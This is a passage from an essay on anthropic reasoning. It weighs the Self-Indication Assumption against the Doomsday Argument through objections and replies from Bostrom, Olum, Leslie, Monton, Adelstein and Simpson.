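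Bostrom replies that the probabilities are credences, a person's rational degrees of belief, and not physical chances, so distant observers don't affect the chance of an asteroid strike. He adds that beliefs about distant places are often connected with beliefs about nearby ones, since otherwise we could never learn about the universe by studying our surroundings. The astronomer Ćirković also defends SSA in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001), but is less sure about some cases. He thinks observers whose light hasn't reached us yet cause no difficulty, but finds it unclear whether to count those who will never be in contact with us.

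Bostrom's reply removes any suspicion that aliens exert a mysterious influence, but it does less to explain why a credence should differ from a chance one already knows. Olum imagines a gambler about to throw fair dice, who will spend her winnings on something like space colonies that would greatly increase the number of future people. If humans are the only observers, then under SSA she should think she is less likely to win than the ordinary odds imply, because a win would make her exceptionally early in history. If she knew of enough other civilisations, both large and small, she could go back to the ordinary odds. Bostrom accepts that beliefs about distant observers can rationally affect one's beliefs about a nearby coin toss. With SIA, the gambler uses the ordinary odds in either case, which is the clearest advantage of Olum's approach over SSA alone.

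The same contrast appears when the uncertainty is about who counts as an observer. Suppose heads creates ten humans, while tails creates the same ten and puts chimpanzees in the other 990 rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong in the reference class, SSA makes heads 99% probable, and if they don't, it leaves heads at 50%. Under SSA, then, you would need to know about the mental capacities of chimpanzees to work out the probability of heads, even though you already know you aren't one. Olum's answer is 50% whether or not chimpanzees count as observers.

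He also points out that the result can depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Suppose the coin toss is a quantum event. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur in separate branches of reality, so both groups exist and the evidence cancels out, but it doesn't cancel out on interpretations with a single outcome. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), see this as a possible benefit, because the number of observers we find might help us decide between the interpretations. That is a fair answer for theories of the universe as a whole, but it is harder to accept that someone waiting for a quantum coin to land should settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics before deciding how likely heads is.

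### Marochnik's planets

Leslie's objection to SIA begins with a real astronomical theory. L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets form only around stars near the corotation distance, where stars orbit the centre of the galaxy at the same rate as its spiral arms turn. The Sun is close to that distance. If Marochnik had proposed this before anyone knew the Sun's position, its discovery would seem to support the theory strongly. Leslie argues that SIA takes that support away.

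Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of stars lie in the favoured zone, that inhabited planets are equally common among stars with planets, and that astronomers at first find Marochnik's theory exactly as credible as the view that planets form everywhere. By Leslie's reasoning, the Sun's position was certain on Marochnik's theory and had a 1% chance on the other, so the credibility of Marochnik's theory rises from 50% to about 99%. Under SIA, the astronomers must first take into account that planets everywhere would mean a hundred times as many observers. This lowers the credibility of Marochnik's theory to about 1%, and the Sun's position only brings it back to 50%, so the theory ends up no more credible than when it was proposed, even though its risky prediction came true.

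Olum replies that the observation does support the theory, raising its probability from 1% to 50%. The theory had a low probability beforehand because it implied so few observers. He compares the situation to a universe in which half the galaxies have planets around every star and half have them only in a special zone. If we found ourselves in that zone, we shouldn't conclude that our galaxy is probably one with few planets, because half the planets in such zones belong to galaxies of the other kind. He then applies the same reasoning to two theories of which only one is true, and admits that the result is "quite counterintuitive".

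Ćirković objects that this begs the question, because calling the theory improbable on the grounds that it implies few observers only restates SIA. Ćirković adds that scientists usually value a theory for being easy to refute, as Marochnik's was. Olum's reply is circular if he meant it as an argument for SIA, but as a defence it does show that SIA lets the evidence count. However, the comparison with galaxies has the same weakness as the random protocol, because both kinds of galaxy exist but only one of the theories is true.

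We can reach Olum's 50% without mentioning possible people. Suppose an astronomer in another galaxy picks out the Sun before knowing anything about it. The chance that it has planets and lies in the favoured zone is 1% on either theory, so finding both leaves the astronomer undecided. Leslie would say our position is different, because we could never have found ourselves beside a star without planets.

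## Bostrom's objection: the presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom shares Leslie's view that only actual people can serve as a sample, but he took several years to decide how much this proved. In 1996 he defined his "self-indication axiom" as the claim that being an observer gives one "some reason to believe that the world contains many observers". He found the axiom dubious, but thought it might be the only consistent way to resist the Doomsday Argument. By *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he had rejected the axiom.

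In the 1996 paper, Bostrom also warns that anyone who takes their existence as evidence must then take their birth rank into account, and that anyone who ignores the second step should ignore the first. He compares this to crossing a street, where you are safe on either side but a bus will hit you if you stop halfway. His later counterexample is about someone who can take the first step but not the second.

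### Why Bostrom gave the idea up

In 1996 Bostrom tested SIA with bets. In his example, a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and one if tails, and a bookmaker exists either way. Someone who rejects SIA seems bound to accept roughly even odds on tails. The bookmaker would offer everyone that bet, because he would collect from ten people after heads and pay only one after tails. The bookmaker and the bettors have the same information, so it looks irrational for both sides to expect a profit.

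Bostrom found that the bookmaker and the people created don't both expect a profit if the bookmaker also reasons by SSA. The bookmaker is one of eleven people after heads and one of two after tails, so finding that he is the bookmaker is evidence for tails. He should put the odds on heads at 2 to 11, while the people created should put them at 20 to 11. Since he collects ten bets after heads and pays one after tails, the price that is fair to him is also fair to them. The test therefore supports neither SIA nor its rejection.

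Another argument for the axiom was that more people would hold true beliefs if everyone accepted it. With the same coin, ten people would be right after heads and only one would be wrong after tails. Bostrom replied that the number of other people who will be right doesn't affect what you should believe. Suppose a king will spread true beliefs throughout his country if you expect his first child to be a son. That might give you a motive to expect a son, but it doesn't make a son more likely.

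Bostrom found an argument about coincidence, which he credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit, more persuasive. A coincidence requires two independent things. If you have amnesia and learn that your birth rank is very low, the match between you and that rank can be evidence, because the two are independent. But you are not independent of your existence, since you had to exist before anyone could single you out. In 1996 Bostrom admitted that he had stated the argument too loosely to refute SIA. He later put it more clearly in the case of the messenger who checks on a possible observer.

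His other charge is that SIA begs the question. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* he suggests that the best thing about SIA may be that it cancels the Doomsday Argument. Anyone who adopts it only for that purpose has assumed the conclusion. Bostrom allows that this reason could carry some weight if the Doomsday Argument were unacceptable and there were no other coherent way to avoid it, but he believes he has one. The charge is fair against anyone with no further reason for SIA, but it doesn't apply to Olum, who argued from cases such as random selection, or to Dieks, who denied that he needed SIA.

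### Two theories and a trillionfold difference

The counterexample is set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, but T2's is much bigger and has a trillion times as many observers. Considerations of symmetry favour neither. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He argues that, by SIA, his own existence already makes T2 about a trillion times more likely than T1.

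| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 10²⁴ | 10³⁶ |
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Odds after applying SIA | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Odds if he also knew he was among the first 10²⁴ observers | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the cancellation that rescues SIA in the human case. The philosopher can't use it, because he would need to know his rank among all observers in the cosmos, not just his rank of 60 billion among humans. By the reasoning of the Doomsday Argument, a low human rank suggests that a large share of intelligent species die out early, but it isn't evidence of how many species there are.

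Bostrom sees no relevant difference between this case and the Incubator. Suppose that heads creates a million people and tails creates one, and that the coin is weighted so that heads has a one in a thousand chance. By SIA, each person who wakes should be 99.9% sure of heads, even though everything they have seen is consistent with tails.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally credible beforehand. He compares the case to one in which everyone accepts a single theory, that many universes exist and some are a trillion times larger than others. Everyone would then expect to be in a large one.

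The comparison again replaces rival possibilities with things that all exist, so it won't persuade Bostrom, but it does help locate the disagreement. Suppose philosophers back T2 in many possible worlds, with T1 true in half of them and T2 in the other half. The philosophers are wrong in half of the worlds, yet only about one philosopher in a trillion is wrong. Whether the argument looks presumptuous or sensible therefore depends on whether we count worlds or the people who use it.

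### Lower priors for larger universes

Olum also offers a way to avoid the philosopher's conclusion. He imagines a crank who believes that every planet has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ copies on "other planes". Scientists all reject the theory, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in that number. SIA will make the crank's theory nearly certain unless its prior probability is smaller than one in that number.

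Olum argues that we need to be this confident that some theories are false, odd as it seems. Suppose a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises to return ten tomorrow. If you refuse because you expect to lose money, you must think the chance of repayment is below one in ten. If you still refuse when he promises $10 million, you must think it is below one in 10 million. The probability you assign to repayment must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum suggests that the prior probability of a cosmological theory should perhaps fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. T2 would then start out far less probable than T1, and SIA would only make them equal.

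Bostrom and Ćirković reply that nothing justifies this penalty. Scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, which is different from preferring a universe with little in it, and cosmologists readily propose enormous or infinite universes. The example also stipulates that the two theories are equally credible, a point Monton makes against Olum too.

They then change the example so that the penalty no longer helps. By 2200 the choice is between T3 and T4. The two theories agree about the size of the universe, but T4 has a trillion times as many observers. On both theories, civilisations are too far apart to see one another. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that an experiment will favour T4, and he loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so he still thinks T4 is a million times more likely than T3 and takes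 the same bet again.

Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that the philosopher is making a fool of himself. But they chose the result of the experiment, and by his reasoning the opposite result was almost certain. The story is better evidence of how much he discounts ordinary findings. He would need a second result like the first to reach even odds, and a third to be convinced that T3 is true.

Olum could penalise a theory for its number of observers instead of its size. That would deal with T4, but it would also undo his defence against the Doomsday Argument. The penalty divides a hypothesis's probability by its population, SIA multiplies it by the same number, and conditioning on birth rank divides it again, so Doom Soon gains exactly the advantage that Leslie said it should have. This is a decisive objection to the general penalty, and it leaves Olum with his first answer, that the presumptuous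 philosopher is right.

### Monton's version without birth rank

Monton agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher is "completely unreasonable", but he doesn't blame SIA. He argues that the philosopher has left out the second shift, which doesn't require a birth rank after all.

In Monton's example, he was alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one particular minute on 9 April 2002. Doom Soon and Doom Late agree about who was alive that day, so exactly one person fits the description on either hypothesis. By SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be that person if Doom Soon is true, so the probabilities shift just as they do with a birth rank. Monton applies the same reasoning to the physicists. If T1 and T2 agree about how many observers there are in some region of space and time, you are a trillion times more likely to be in that region if T1 is true. This cancels the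 effect of SIA and makes the theories equally probable again.

Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, answers that Monton implicitly relies on knowledge of birth rank. That is plausible for the human example, because someone who knows the date also knows roughly how many people came before them. Bostrom and Ćirković also disagree with Monton, arguing in a note that one needs to know one's rank in the whole cosmos.

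Monton is right that an exact rank is unnecessary, since any description will do if it fits the same number of people on both hypotheses. But unlike Doom Soon and Doom Late, which share a past, two rival theories of the cosmos need not share a region. If T2's universe is larger but has similar contents, it will contain more places that fit any description of our region. We could pick out the region as "here", but then we would be choosing it because we are in it, and the dispute is about how to treat that fact.

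His method would also be a problem for Bostrom. Without SIA to offset it, the second shift would make T1 a trillion times more likely than T2. A philosopher who rejected SIA could then tell the physicists to cancel their experiment, this time because T1 was so much more likely.

The original problem also arises for a rival rule to SIA called full non-indexical conditioning, on which your evidence is that someone with exactly your experiences exists somewhere. Such a person is more likely to exist in a universe with more observers, and Brewer and colleagues find that the rule leads to similarly inappropriate conclusions about life elsewhere.

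### Infinitely many observers

Leslie had another objection to SIA, which was one of Bostrom's favourites. If you give any probability to an infinite population, multiplying by the number of observers makes you certain that there are infinitely many, even if you know that they came from a random process that was extremely unlikely to produce so many. In a 1998 exchange with Bostrom, Hanson pointed out that this requires a prior greater than zero, and that calling infinite universes possible is not enough to give them one. Bostrom still found the conclusion hard to accept.

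In 1996 he called this problem very serious but not conclusive, because infinities cause trouble throughout probability and decision theory. By 2002 he thought it counted clearly against SIA. He argued that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle just by noticing that they exist.

Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) gives a finite version, in which the probability of a total population N falls off as 1/N, up to a limit of 10¹⁰⁰. Multiplying by N makes every total equally probable, which puts 99% of the probability between 10⁹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the choice of limit. Learning your birth rank restores the original 1/N in this finite case, but the method fails for an infinite population, because your chance of having any particular rank among infinitely many people is zero, and infinity times zero is undefined.

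Two other arguments compare SIA with what astronomers observe. Ćirković considers counting only the observers inside our event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us. A horizon limits their number, so SIA should lead us to expect a universe without one, but evidence since 1998 suggests that ours has one. This is a problem only if we leave out the observers beyond the horizon. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) discusses our failure to find other civilisations. SIA favours a crowded universe, so its supporters need something that suppresses observers, and the paper takes this as tacit support for its own model of a destructive infection. However, searches have so far covered only a small volume of space.

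In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein says that SIA gives us strong reason to think every possible person exists, which is an even stronger conclusion than the one Bostrom objects to. He notes that some philosophers reach similar conclusions on other grounds, such as David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. This makes the conclusion less outlandish, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's objection to being certain of it without empirical evidence.

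### Whether anything else stops the Doomsday Argument

Bostrom doesn't accept the Doomsday Argument either. In his later theory, a person reasons as if their current observer-moment, a brief stretch of an observer's life, were randomly selected from a reference class of such moments. That class can change with what the person knows. The argument then works only if we assume that the relevant moments of early and late humans belong in the same class. Bostrom thinks we are free to reject that assumption and probably should.

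Adelstein argues that only SIA avoids the Doomsday Argument's conclusion. On any other view, your existence alone doesn't favour a larger population, so nothing offsets the evidence your early birth rank gives for a smaller one.

To show that a narrower reference class doesn't help, he imagines Adam before Eve exists. Adam doesn't know who he is or when he lives, and thinks it equally likely that the first human will have billions of descendants or none. Then a voice tells him that he is the first human, and that God will create Eve unless twenty coins all land heads. If creating Eve would lead to ten billion people in total, SSA puts the odds at about 9,500 to 1 that every coin will land heads. Adam can't treat his identity as irrelevant to how many people there will be. Learning that he was a later human would have proved that there are many people so, as with the urns, learning that he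 is the first has to be evidence that there are few.

This is a problem for Bostrom, because Adam clearly could have been any of those people as far as he knew. If Bostrom's reference classes stop Adam from treating the news as ordinary evidence, Bostrom has to explain why. A more radical response is to deny that Adam had to start with any particular probabilities. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that we are never rationally required to assign one probability rather than another to claims that are purely about who or when we are. On this view, neither Adelstein's argument nor SIA has a fixed starting point. *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, a forum post replying to one of Adelstein's blog essays, also rejects the conventional frameworks.

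Adelstein answers the presumptuous philosopher objection by distinguishing past events from future ones. Suppose a device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and that otherwise a thousand times as many people will live. SSA alone raises the chance of a 47 from 2% to about 95%, while adding SIA keeps it at 2%. SIA can still make us confident that an unlikely past event led to many people, but we often believe in unlikely past events because of what we now observe. A future event can't have left us any evidence. This distinction is an advantage for SIA, though it doesn't make odds of a trillion to one any easier to accept.

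He adds that nobody should be completely sure of SIA. Someone who is 90% confident in it, and otherwise thinks the two theories equally likely, ends up about 95% confident of T2 and still has good reason to run the experiment. This makes the philosopher more reasonable by having him doubt SIA, so it can't count in SIA's favour.

Adelstein's best reply is that SSA faces a similar problem. In his example, archaeologists find strong evidence that a quadrillion prehistoric humans once lived, all similar enough to us to belong in our reference class. If 100 billion humans have lived since, the chance of being one of the later ones is only about 1 in 10,000, so an opponent of SIA should doubt the evidence before looking at it. A forum post called *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* makes the same complaint with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which tails leads to a vast number of awakenings. Thirders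 are almost certain of tails before they know the day, and halfers become almost certain of heads once they learn it is the first day. The presumptuous philosopher is therefore a reason to distrust SIA, but a much weaker reason to prefer SSA.

Adelstein also tries to show that the philosopher is right. Suppose there are a vast number of eggs, and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatched, you have excellent evidence that they all did. This is correct, but unhatched eggs still exist, like the subjects left in Olum's waiting rooms. Someone who thinks this makes them different from people who were never created can accept the reasoning about eggs and still reject the philosopher's.

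### Doomsday arguments that accept SIA

SIA may not rule out every argument for doom. Adelstein discusses one that Katja Grace published in 2010. We see no alien civilisations, so something must usually prevent planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If the obstacle comes early, for example because life rarely begins, there will be few observers like us. If it comes late, there will be many, so SIA favours a late obstacle that we have yet to face. Adelstein accepts this preference but doubts that it means we are doomed. If the universe contains infinitely many people, for example, there are equally many whether the obstacle is early or late.

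Simpson tries to revive the original argument by allowing both the number of civilisations and their sizes to vary. He imagines twenty balls in ten urns, with the balls in each urn numbered from 1. Every urn might hold two balls, five urns might hold between three and five each, or one urn might hold all twenty. Someone mixes the balls and draws a number 3. This rules out the first arrangement and favours the second over the third by five to one, because the second has five balls with that number and the third has one. SIA makes no difference, since the total is twenty in each case.

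Simpson treats civilisations as urns and assumes that about 100 billion humans have been born so far. From this he derives a probability of B/(B + 100 billion) that fewer than B more people will be born, so there is an even chance that fewer than another 100 billion will be. At current birth rates, that many births would take about 700 years. He estimates the risk of extinction at about 0.2% a year, or 13% by the end of this century.

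The result depends on assuming that the total population doesn't depend on the size of civilisations, so that larger civilisations have to be fewer. If the choice is instead between five urns of four balls and five urns of twenty, each arrangement has five balls numbered 3. SIA favours the larger urns by five to one, because they hold five times as many balls, and drawing a 3 favours the smaller urns by the same factor. The two factors cancel exactly, as in Olum's calculation. This case seems closer to ours, because the number of planets on which intelligent life arises doesn't depend on how long each civilisation later survives. Simpson's forecast therefore holds under SIA only if his assumption about the total is right, and he gives no strong reason to prefer it.
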